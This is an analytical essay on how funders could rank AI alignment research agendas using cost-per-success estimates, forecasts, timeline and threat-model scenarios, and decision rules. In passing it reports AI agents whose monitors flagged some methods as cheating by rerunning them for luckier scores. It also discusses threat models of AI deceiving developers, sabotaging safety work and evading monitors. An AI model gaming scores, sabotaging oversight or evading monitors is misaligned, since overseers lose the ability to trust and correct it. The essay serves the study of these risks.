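The rough step can compare agendas by their expected cost per success, which is cost divided by the probability of success. Suppose agenda X costs $10 million and has a 0.2 chance of success, while agenda Y costs $30 million and has a 0.5 chance. The expected cost per success is $50 million for X and $60 million for Y, so X looks better.

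If X turns out to cost $20 million, its expected cost per success rises to $100 million and Y is clearly ahead. The two agendas tie if X costs just $12 million, an overrun of only 20%, or if its chance of success is 0.17 instead of 0.2. A panel therefore can't tell which agenda to prefer from estimates that are only accurate to a factor of two.

The rough step can still identify large differences. If each cost estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the ranking of two agendas is reliable only when one's expected cost per success is more than four times the other's. If each probability could also be off by a factor of two, the difference must be more than sixteenfold. These are worst cases, and errors in the same direction partly cancel out. The same people should therefore make all the estimates using the same method, because a bias that affects every package equally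 doesn't change the ranking.

Expected cost per success can mislead because it assumes a funder can buy any number of attempts. With $30 million, a funder could back three teams on X or one on Y. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, just below Y's 0.5. If they all depend on the same doubtful idea, the chance stays at about 0.2 however many teams try. Estimators should therefore say whether they doubt the team or the idea.

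### Can anyone predict whether research will work?

Someone has to judge the probability in these sums. The research on grant review in the previous section shows that experts often disagree about proposals, but even reviewers who agree may be wrong about the results.

Machine learning offers a fairly clean test of predictions about research, because someone can run the experiments and check. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will work better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers.

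Later work has been more encouraging. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites studies in which language models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for this task on 11,488 pairs of ideas with known outcomes, collected from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

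A funder needs to know more than which idea is better, however. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* points out that a choice between two ideas doesn't reveal how strongly the model prefers one, so it has five frontier models predict the actual score for each of 288 ideas. To estimate expected cost per success, a forecaster must also give each idea an accurate probability of success. If the correct probabilities are 0.5 for Y and 0.2 for X, a person who gives them 0.6 and 0.1 is right that Y is likelier to succeed but reverses their order on cost per success, putting Y at $50 million and X at $100 million.

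*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides some indirect evidence about human experts in alignment. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for fixing seven known faults in AI models. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours, but could not test or revise the idea. For three of the faults, no idea scored above zero once the study excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

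Participants in this contest proposed ideas rather than forecasts, and the scoring was harsh. A method got zero unless it improved results on every one of the three to five tests for its fault. Still, experienced people with a day to think often proposed something that didn't work, on problems far better defined than most alignment agendas. That is a reason to distrust any single estimate of a three-year programme's chance of success. Nobody appears to have tested how well specialists forecast the outcome of whole alignment agendas.

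A commissioner could run such a test before hiring anyone by asking candidates to judge finished but little-known projects. The test would need many projects, because a person guessing at random on 45 pairs would still get 60% or more right about 12% of the time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* sets aside that many pairs for comparison with human experts.

### Who could do the estimating

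A contractor is the obvious choice for estimating staff and compute costs. It can apply the same method to every package, and its contract can keep it independent of the panel and the teams. But Aerospace's main asset is its database, and an alignment contractor would have to build one from old grants, including their budgets, their delays and what they produced. Funders hold most of those records and could start sharing them before the exercise begins.

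Alignment packages would also be much smaller than the projects reviewed in astronomy. The 2010 astronomy survey generally sent NASA projects to the contractor only if they cost more than about $350 million. A $4 million debate package is too small to fund months of engineering review. If the commissioner allowed 2% of the price for evaluation, the estimator would have $80,000, enough for a few weeks of skilled work. This is another reason to reserve the detailed step for a handful of packages.

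Government institutes that test AI models would be better placed to judge claims about access, because their staff may know what a developer can safely open to outsiders and how long that takes to arrange. But an institute that funds or does alignment research would be judging its competitors, and one that relies on companies for access might hesitate to call a company's plan unrealistic. Asking an institute about specific facts, such as whether an open model could replace a closed one in a given experiment, would be safer than asking it to judge overall merit.

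Paid forecasters have less at stake in any agenda. They need questions with a clear answer and a date, which suits the nine-month test in the debate package. The commissioner could ask them, for example, whether debate will help reviewers catch at least 20% more errors by next July. Whether debate will keep a future superhuman system honest is a poor question for them, because nobody can score the answer in time. The commissioner should pay for accuracy over many questions, so that a forecaster gains nothing from pleasing a particular team.

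Rival research teams probably know best what could go wrong. A group that has already tried to train debating models will notice if a plan needs twice the compute budgeted. But rivals gain if the panel rates the package lower, so the panel could ask them for a list of specific problems, publish it with the applicants' reply, and have someone else estimate the probability of success.

Short pilot studies give the panel results, rather than more opinions, to base its estimates on. To prepare for the latest planetary survey, NASA funded 11 studies of possible missions. Those were design studies, but an alignment pilot could also run a small version of the experiment.

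A pilot might lower the expected cost per success for Agenda X. Suppose a $500,000 pilot has an 80% chance of passing if the full project would succeed and a 30% chance if it would fail. X starts with a 20% chance of success, so there is a 16% chance that the project would succeed and the pilot passes, and a 24% chance that the project would fail but the pilot passes. The pilot therefore passes 40% of the time, and a pass raises the chance of success to 40% (0.16 / 0.40). If the full $10 million is spent only after a pass, expected spending is $500,000 plus 40% of $10 million, or $4.5 million. Dividing by the 16% chance that the project is funded and succeeds gives an expected cost per success of about $28 million, down from $50 million without a pilot.

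These figures are invented, and the gain depends on how informative the pilot is. If half of all pilots passed regardless of the project's prospects, the cost per success would rise to $55 million. Even the more informative pilot would reject one in five projects that would have worked. Pilots also favour agendas with quick, measurable results, so theoretical work may need a different test, such as whether the team can prove a simplified case.

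No single evaluator covers everything, so the detailed step should probably split the work. A contractor would estimate each package's cost, forecasters would estimate the probability of its first decisive result, and rivals would raise objections. Packages near the funding line would then get pilots, because a better estimate is most likely to change the decision there.

### When AI systems run the experiments

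Past grants may soon be a poor guide to what alignment research will cost, because AI systems can now do some of it. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known model faults, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the score.

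The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the human researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, according to the study, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than one researcher for an eight-hour day.

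An estimator should not simply divide research budgets by 38, because the $4 covers only the cost of running the language model behind the agent. It excludes the chips used to train the target models and the people who design and check the tests. The $150 also excludes compute. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment published in April, gives $22 an hour including model training. That experiment used a different model on a different task, but human pay is only about seven times its figure.

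The comparison of results also favours the agents, which could learn from every score while the humans got one attempt. For each fault, the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, so part of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier companies might have produced stronger ideas.

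Some drawbacks and expenses may turn up later. The agents' winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check for lost abilities let these drops through because it had too few test questions to detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, in most cases because the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but someone has to build and pay for that monitoring.

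The most important limit for a ranking is that all ten faults have public tests that give a score within minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that people find hard to check, which includes much of scalable oversight. The April experiment did involve a scalable oversight problem, training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, but in a version with a single objective score. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

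The August study had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The company that sells the agents produced both studies, so an outside team should repeat the work before a panel relies on the prices.

Despite these doubts, automation could change a ranking. Suppose half of agenda Y's $30 million budget pays for experiments that agents could run at a tenth of the cost. Y's total cost would fall to $16.5 million and its expected cost per success to $33 million, well below X's $50 million. If agents could take over only a tenth of the budget, Y would cost about $55 million per success and X would still rank higher. The two tie when agents can take over a little under a fifth of Y's budget.

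A panel that looks only at cost would tend to favor problems with convenient tests, because agents make those cheaper to work on. Problems without such tests might deserve more of the human researchers' time because agents help less with them. Estimators should give two costs for each package, one for a human team and one for a team using agents, and list the hours of human checking separately.

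## Rankings that depend on timelines and threat models

How quickly AI systems take over research affects both the value and the cost of a research agenda. Ten years of theoretical work may come too late if AI systems outgrow human oversight in three. An agenda's value also depends on the kind of danger, because a monitor that catches deliberate sabotage may miss an ordinary mistake. A panel can account for both timelines and threats with a conditional ranking, which orders agendas separately for each of several scenarios. Particle physicists have similarly ranked projects under different budgets.

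### One plan for two budgets

In 2023, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) drew up a ten-year plan for particle physics in the United States. The Department of Energy gave it two budgets. The baseline followed the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act until 2027 and then grew by 3% a year. The lower budget grew by 2% a year from 2024 to 2033. P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2023) assumes 3% inflation, so the lower budget would lose about 9% of its buying power over ten years.

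Under both budgets, the top priority was to finish major projects that were already under way, as Peterson (2023), in *US Particle Physics Leaders Agree on Priorities for Next Decade*, reports. P5 then ranked five major new projects:

1. CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the oldest light in the universe
2. An expansion of DUNE, a neutrino experiment
3. A contribution to a collider abroad that would study the Higgs boson
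4. A large dark matter detector
5. IceCube-Gen2, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole

The five projects kept the same ranking under the lower budget, but three of them changed in size, date or location. DUNE would have to wait for a stronger beam and a better near detector, the collider contribution would be later and smaller, and the United States would play a reduced part in a dark matter experiment abroad. CMB-S4 kept its full scope. IceCube-Gen2 did too, despite ranking last, probably because the two budgets covered only the Department of Energy and P5 had no information on budget limits for IceCube-Gen2.

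The panel also considered a budget above the baseline. Of the 18 construction projects it assessed, 10 got the same answer under all three budgets. These are the other eight:

| Project | Less favorable | Baseline | More favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs collider abroad | Delay | Build | Build |
| Stronger beam for DUNE | Research only | Build | Build |
| Better near detector for DUNE | Don't build | Build | Build |
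| Larger underground laboratory | Don't build | Build | Build |
| New booster accelerator at Fermilab | Research only | Research only | Build if a review approves |
| Spec-S5, a survey of cosmic evolution | Research only | Research only | Build |
| Fourth far detector for DUNE | Research only | Research only | Build |
| Second large dark matter detector | Don't build | Don't build | Build |

Ranking projects is easier when the budget is uncertain than when the timeline is. A smaller budget limits what a funder can buy but doesn't make a telescope's observations less valuable, which is probably why P5 could keep a single ranking across budgets. A short timeline makes slow research less valuable, so it could change the ranking of alignment agendas. Congress also sets the budget every year, but nobody can confirm a timeline until most of it has passed.

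### Rules for changing course

A funder with a conditional ranking needs to know when to switch scenarios. Space scientists handle this with decision rules, which are if-then instructions that a panel agrees on in advance. The 2010 astronomy survey was the first whose statement of task called for them, although the 2007 Earth science survey had already included some.

The 2013 solar survey recommended that if its budget fell, NASA should first shrink or delay its larger missions. If that didn't save enough, it should scale back a planned increase in the launch rate of small missions. As a last step, it should delay an increase in research funding. By fiscal year 2015, NASA had already reached the last step.

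The 2011 planetary survey included a cheaper programme that matched NASA's own budget guidance, but even this proved too optimistic by the time the report came out. A panel should therefore include at least one scenario worse than its commissioner expects.

Rules can also depend on discoveries. The 2010 astronomy survey made one space mission conditional on telescopes finding B-modes, a pattern in ancient light that would be a trace of the universe's earliest expansion. It also called for NASA to scale back a planned X-ray observatory if its cost passed $2 billion. The cost rule never mattered because of overruns on the James Webb Space Telescope and changes in Europe's X-ray programme.

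The National Academies advise panels to write clear if-then rules, label them and collect them in one section of the report. General concepts such as "balance" make poor triggers because people interpret them differently. Under the 2007 Earth science survey's rules, NASA would delay later missions if a mission's cost grew by about 10%, which is a good trigger because anyone can check it. NASA would also cancel missions that "substantially overrun", a poor trigger because people can disagree about how large an overrun has to be.

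The National Academies also want rules to be strategic, meaning that they cover how priorities change under stated circumstances. They would leave tactical details, such as the response to a failed mission, to the agency, which can handle them better at the time. For the largest projects, they recommend rules for cancellation as well as for cuts, so that one project's overruns don't damage the rest of the programme.

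As of 2015, agencies had used only rules for responding to bad news, though the Academies thought rules for good news were important too. In alignment research, good news might be a pause in AI development that gives slower agendas time to finish.

### No single timeline will do

Forecasts from 2026 are too far apart to justify a panel ranking research only for the likeliest timeline.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its short timelines, predicts when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, only three months after the group published its forecasting model, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

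*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the dates had moved slightly earlier again by August. Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so even in this group, one forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the milestone is more than eight years away.

Other groups expect longer timelines. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033 and the range was 2027 to 2045. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered a broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They were asked when there would be a 50%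 chance of full automation of tasks or occupations, and half of the answers fell between around 2045 and some date after 2120.

Part of this gap comes from differences between the milestones. Automating software engineering is easier than automating most jobs, and several summit attendees said they gave later dates because of physical work. But the summit survey suggests that timelines affect priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. All of them were attending an event about existential risk, so a more varied panel would probably disagree more.

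New evidence has not settled the matter. In November, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so an outside panel could not judge how much weight the researchers' conclusion deserves.

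In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. The length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's tests implied. A panel that chose one timeline would be taking a side in this dispute, and many readers would reject its ranking for that reason alone.

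### Plans that already vary by scenario

Some writers on AI safety strategy already plan for more than one timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look best in the 2027 scenario. Building a safety research community in China looks better in the later ones, because it takes a long time and China is more likely to be a leader in AI by then.

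*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by political will, which determines how much time there is for safety work. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company using its lead of two to nine months, and Plan D relies on a small team with little support inside a company. Plan E covers a near-total lack of effort, so its aim is to build political will. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, and he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

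*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest published plan. The report covers four futures, ranging from light regulation much like today's to an international halt on frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher prefer the halt, which seems to depend on the fewest conditions.

Other exercises, such as the Peregrine interviews, with their two-year horizon, and *What's the short timeline plan?*, cover only one future. One reader objected that the latter plan gives little space to alignment techniques and relies on control, evaluations and readable model reasoning, which help only if developers stop deploying models that turn out to be scheming. Any list for short timelines is likely to have this weakness, since quick measures tend to crowd out slower ones.

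These plans choose between strategies for a whole field, company or government. A funder would still not know whether debate should come ahead of interpretability in 2027 or 2035. But the plans show that people can describe a few futures in enough detail to reason about them.

### Filling in the cells

The panel would start by choosing a milestone. The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss timelines often have different milestones in mind. The most useful one for alignment research is probably Forethought's, the date when AI can do AI research without people, because work that only humans can do would become much less valuable after that. The panel could then define a short timeline as less than four years to the milestone and a long one as more than four. It could count any pause in development as extra time, which would also cover much of what Greenblatt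 means by political will without adding another set of scenarios.

Next, the panel would pick a few threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI could cause severe harm. Two would be enough to start with. In the first, an AI system deliberately deceives its developers and sabotages their safety work. In the second, an AI system makes unintentional errors in safety research that people fail to notice. The panel would separate these threat models mainly because they call for different research, and it could merge them if every agenda scored the same under both.

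Panel members would then score each agenda under every combination of timeline and threat model. The same members should score an agenda under all the combinations, so that a generous or strict scorer affects each score equally. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two agendas. Agenda A develops ways for people to check research that is too hard for them to judge alone, and agenda B builds monitors to detect sabotage by AI systems.

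| Agenda | Short timeline, sabotage | Short timeline, unnoticed error | Long timeline, sabotage | Long timeline, unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checking difficult research | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| B: monitoring for sabotage | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Under a short timeline, B scores higher because developers could start using monitors soon, while A scores badly because its methods would not be ready. B's scores fall by two points under a long timeline, when companies would probably build monitors anyway.

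The panel should publish these cells before anyone attaches probabilities to them. If members already know the probabilities, they can adjust their scores to get the overall order they want. Early publication also lets readers who reject the panel's forecasts apply their own.

### From cells to a decision

A funder has to spend its money before it knows which scenario will occur. It can calculate an expected value by multiplying each score by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. If the two threat models are equally likely under either timeline, A averages 2 under a short timeline and 9 under a long one, and B averages 7 and 5, respectively.

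If p is the probability of a short timeline, the expected value of A is 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p. The expected value of B is 7p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 2p. The two are equal when p is 4/9, or about 44%. B ranks higher when p is above this switching probability, and A ranks higher when p is below it.

The switching probability is more useful to a funder than a single ranking because using it doesn't require an exact forecast. Here it is 44%, so a funder should choose B whether they put the chance of a short timeline at 50% or 70%. They need a more precise estimate only if theirs is close to 44%.

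The threat models matter just as much in this example. B leads once p exceeds 22% if sabotage has a 75% chance of being the main danger, but only once p exceeds 67% if that chance is 25%. Two funders with the same timeline could therefore choose different agendas and each be right by its own estimates.

Errors in the scores also change the switching probability. If the threat models are again equally likely, raising A's long-timeline average from 9 to 10 changes the switching probability to 50%, and lowering the average to 8 changes it to 37.5%. As the reviews of grant applications showed, a one-point difference between panels would not be surprising, so the panel should publish a range for the switching probability.

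Adding up the cells also assumes that a point under a short timeline is worth as much as a point under a long one. Forethought argues that it may not be, because it estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. If a funder accepts this and counts long-timeline points as worth 40% more, the switching probability rises to about 53%. But Forethought calls its note rough, and the estimate depends mainly on political judgements about concentrated power and authoritarian governments. An alignment panel has no special expertise in either, so it should score only the reduction in risk and leave this adjustment to the funder.

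The value of p also depends on whether the forecast behind it allows for deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. If a funder defines a short timeline as an automated coder before 2030 and uses Halstead's figure of 60% for p, B leads. If there is also a 30% chance that governments or companies delay the milestone past 2030, p falls to 42% (0.6 × 0.7), and A leads. Some people are working for such a delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes using global regulation to postpone access to superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

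### Choosing without probabilities

A funder that doesn't trust any forecast can use minimax regret. Regret is how much less a choice achieves in a scenario than the best choice would have. The funder finds each agenda's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the agenda whose largest regret is smallest.

| Agenda | Short timeline | Long timeline | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
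|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Minimax regret favors B because B's worst-case regret is 4 points, compared with 5 for A. But ignoring probabilities can lead to odd decisions. If the chance of a short timeline were only 5%, A would have an expected value of 8.65 and B 5.1, yet minimax regret would still pick B.

The method's ranking also depends on which agendas are listed. Suppose the panel adds agenda C, which is worth 0 under a short timeline and 11 under a long one. The largest regret is now 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. A now wins, although nothing about A or B has changed and the funder would not choose C. A supporter of A could exploit this by nominating C. Ranking by expected value avoids this problem, because adding C never changes the order of A and B.

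Minimax regret is more helpful when a funder can split its money. If results are proportional to spending, putting 4/9 of the budget into A and 5/9 into B limits the largest regret to about 2.2 points, roughly half that of funding B alone. This split fits thezvi's advice to avoid both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. These figures are approximate because a team with four-ninths of its budget may not achieve four-ninths of its results. Still, the calculation gives a funder that distrusts forecasts a reason not to put all its money into one agenda.

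For most funders, expected value with a published switching probability is the better main method, and minimax regret is a useful check. If the two methods favor different options, as they would here with p at 30%, the funder knows that its choice depends on trusting a forecast.

A decision rule can then tie funding to the switching probability. For example, if the median estimate of p from three named forecasting groups is above 55% at two checks six months apart, new grants go mainly to B. If it is below 35% at two checks, they go mainly to A. The gap between the thresholds and the repeated checks limit how often funding shifts when forecasts swing. The AI Futures Project moved its medians by about a year and a half between two updates, and a research team can't dismiss and rehire its staff that often.

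### Too many cells

Each added scenario requires a new set of ratings. Three timelines, four threat models and three budgets would make 36 scenarios. Reliable scores on 40 agendas take 320 to 560 ratings per scenario, so the panel would have to collect between 11,520 and 20,160 ratings, which is more than anyone would answer carefully.

Using two timelines and two threat models brings the total down to between 1,280 and 2,240 ratings. The panel could reduce it further by scoring all the agendas in one of the four cells and then asking which scores would change in the others. Many might not change, since ten of P5's 18 projects got the same answer under every budget. If half the alignment agendas needed new scores in the other three cells, the total would be 800 to 1,400 ratings. That is still more than O'Brien and colleagues collected from 53 volunteers, so the exercise would have to pay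 its raters or start with a shorter list.

Some cells may not affect the ranking. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that a researcher who is convinced that catastrophe is likely soon, and that no available approach would reduce its chance, should still work on long-term projects, because only they have a chance of helping. Similarly, if a panel gives every agenda the same score under a short timeline, the long-timeline scores determine the order, however likely a short timeline is. The panel would save effort by checking early whether the agendas' scores differ in each cell.

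### Funders who choose a convenient scenario

If the exercise produces several rankings, a funder can nearly always find one that suits it. For example, if agenda A ranks high when timelines are long, a foundation that already supports A can defend its grants by saying that timelines are long.

A single ranking doesn't remove this problem, because the panel still has to assume some timeline and readers may never learn which. With conditional rankings, the foundation has to say publicly that it puts the chance of a short timeline below 44%, and critics can ask why. The Department of Energy set P5's two budgets before the panel chose its projects. An alignment commissioner could similarly specify in the statement of task which forecasts it will use and on what date it will read them. Everyone could then see if it broke that commitment.

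Funders may also have good reasons to weight the scenarios differently. Forethought suggests that researchers who can start work immediately should focus on short timelines, while funders may achieve more by planning for medium ones. If timelines are short, there would be plenty of money but too few trained people and projects to spend it on. A panel should therefore expect honest readers of the same table to make different decisions.

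### Mistakes that everyone shares

Separate scenarios don't help if the panel makes the same mistake in all of them. Suppose every member believes, based on today's tests, that monitors can catch a deceptive model, but future models learn to evade them. B's scores for sabotage might then fall from 10 to 3 under a short timeline and from 8 to 1 under a long one, which would raise the switching probability from 44% to 83%. No plausible dispute about timelines would change the choice between A and B as much.

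Different groups' forecasts can also be wrong in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Averaging those three groups' forecasts would not have fixed the error.

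Agreement between forecasting methods can be misleading when the same people choose the numbers for each. The AI Futures Project did this for three methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, and found it somewhat encouraging that they gave similar dates. But the forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured results that confirmed their views.

A panel can't fully answer this objection, because it can't test assumptions that nobody thinks to question. It can reduce the damage by listing the few assumptions that most of its scores depend on and recalculating the ranking as if each were false. It can also ask one group to forecast timelines and another to score agendas, so that one group's optimism doesn't affect both.

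### Agendas that cannot wait

Forethought warns that some work aimed at long timelines suffers if it is deferred. Training researchers and building organisations take years, and each stage depends on the one before. A funder that uses a conditional ranking to put its money into B now, and switches to A only if timelines turn out to be long, might therefore set A back.

Suppose the funder waits three years for better information before starting A, and the delay cuts A's long-timeline value from 9 to 4. B is worth 5 under a long timeline, so switching to A would no longer be worthwhile. For slow agendas, the panel should add a delayed-start score to the table. If that score is much lower than the original, the funder could pay now for a small team to take the agenda as far as its first decisive result, which would keep the option open at a fraction of the full price.

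Starting slow agendas may also have some value even if timelines are short. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AIs could take over whatever research humans leave unfinished. An incomplete agenda would give them a direction that people had chosen, so the field would depend less on the AIs' judgement about what to study.

If this raises A's short-timeline average from 2 to 4, the switching probability rises from 44% to 57%. The case for the increase depends mainly on whether AI systems can make progress on open-ended problems before they become dangerous. Chen and colleagues' agents did well on faults with quick, automatic tests, which is weak evidence about agendas such as A, where the difficulty is checking the work. Nesov's argument could also justify almost any unfinished research. A panel should give extra points only to agendas whose researchers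 can specify what they would hand over, such as a precise statement of the problem, a record of failed approaches and a way to recognise a solution.

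## How often to repeat the exercise

Decision rules cover the changes that a panel foresees. They don't help when someone proposes a new agenda or an experiment discredits an old one, so a panel eventually has to score the field again. Space scientists do this about every ten years, which is far too slow for alignment research. It is harder to say how often an alignment panel should do it, partly because "how often" can refer to three different intervals.

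### Three intervals

How current the advice is when a funder acts on it depends on three periods: the production time, from the request for advice to the published ranking; the repeat interval, from one edition to the next; and the funding delay, from publication to the day money reaches a research team. A funder could commission a new edition every year and still act on outdated advice if each edition took two years to write.

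| Exercise | Production time | Repeat interval | Funding delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decadal survey | 18 to 24 months, after up to a year on the statement of task | About 10 years, with a midterm assessment after 5 | Years, through annual federal budgets |
| P5 | 11 months planned, 14 at most | About 9 years | Also depends on annual federal budgets |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | About a year, with two updates in between | None, because it directs no budget |

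According to P5's log, two federal agencies requested the advice on 2 November 2022, and the panel held its kick-off meeting three months later, once its leaders had filled the seats. It then spent four months on town halls, the first of which received three times as many requests to speak as it had room for. Closed sessions ran from the end of May into August, with publication planned for October. A separate group formed in April to check costs and presented preliminary findings about ten weeks later, which was less time than the town halls took. Snowmass, a community study, had already collected the field's ideas before P5 began, but a first alignment exercise would have to do that work itself.

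Funding a survey's recommendations can take longer than producing them. US law requires NASA to take decadal surveys into account in its annual budget request, but funding fell short of the 2010 astronomy survey's assumptions. Five years after that survey, according to the National Academies, only its highest-priority projects had started. Foundations can move faster. One funder of alignment research takes about five months from opening a call for proposals to paying grants.

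Production time also matters less if a panel waits until late to settle its conclusions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science of AI risk for governments. Planning began in February 2025 and the report came out a year later, but it covers evidence published up to the end of November, so the newest material was only about two months old when it was published. Late changes are easier in a review like this, which makes no policy recommendations, than in a ranking, where moving one agenda up pushes others down.

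### What fresh advice is worth

A small model with invented numbers shows how the intervals interact. Suppose fully current advice is worth V a year. For example, if a foundation makes $100 million in new grants each year and the advice moves $20 million to work that achieves twice as much per dollar, V is $20 million.

The advice loses value at a rate λ. Each edition costs C, takes d years to produce and stays in use for T years, until the next one replaces it. The average net value per year is:

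[V·e^(−λd)·(1 − e^(−λT))/λ − C]/T

The term e^(−λd) is the share of the advice's value left on publication day. Multiplying by (1 − e^(−λT))/λ adds up that value over the T years the advice is used. The formula then subtracts the cost and divides by T to give a yearly figure.

If advice loses half its value every year, λ is about 0.69. Advice that starts at $20 million a year is worth $14.1 million a year after the six months it takes to produce the edition, and $7.1 million a year one year after publication. Its total value over that first year in print is $10.2 million, or $8.2 million after subtracting the edition's $2 million cost. The table gives the net value in millions of dollars a year for other intervals.

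| Production time | New edition every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.0 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

With yearly editions, cutting production from a year to six months adds $3 million a year. Publishing every six months instead of every year adds nothing, because the extra editions cost more than the fresher advice is worth. If production takes two years, as it does for a decadal survey, even the best repeat interval delivers less than a quarter of the value of yearly editions produced in six months. A commissioner should therefore work on production time before debating the repeat interval.

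The funding delay lowers the value of the advice just as production time does, because the advice grows more outdated while applicants wait. Adding five months to d cuts the value of the six-month, yearly design from $8.2 million to $5.6 million. A funder could recover some of that loss by opening applications before the ranking appears and choosing among them afterwards.

The results depend heavily on how fast advice decays. With a five-year half-life and six months of production, a yearly edition is worth $15.4 million and an edition every two years $15.3 million, so there would be little reason to convene a panel every year. If broad problems go out of date more slowly than methods, as the two Singapore documents suggested, the panel could keep its threat models and problem areas unchanged for several years and revisit only the agendas within them.

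Under the model, if advice has a one-year half-life, an outside review that adds three months to production reduces the advice's value by 16%. The review is therefore worth the wait only if it makes the advice at least 19% better. Catching a badly wrong cost estimate might improve the advice that much, but a third round of comments on the wording probably wouldn't.

### A full edition every year

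The team behind the International AI Safety Report doesn't think a yearly edition is enough. The first edition came out in January 2025. In October its chair, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, introduced a shorter update, explaining that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the report's team in Transformer, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first edition appeared, and millions of people were using them daily by the time of the update. The report's *First key update* (2025) is dated 15 October and its *Second key update* (2025) 25 November. Both came shortly before the next full edition, so they did little for readers in the spring and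 summer.

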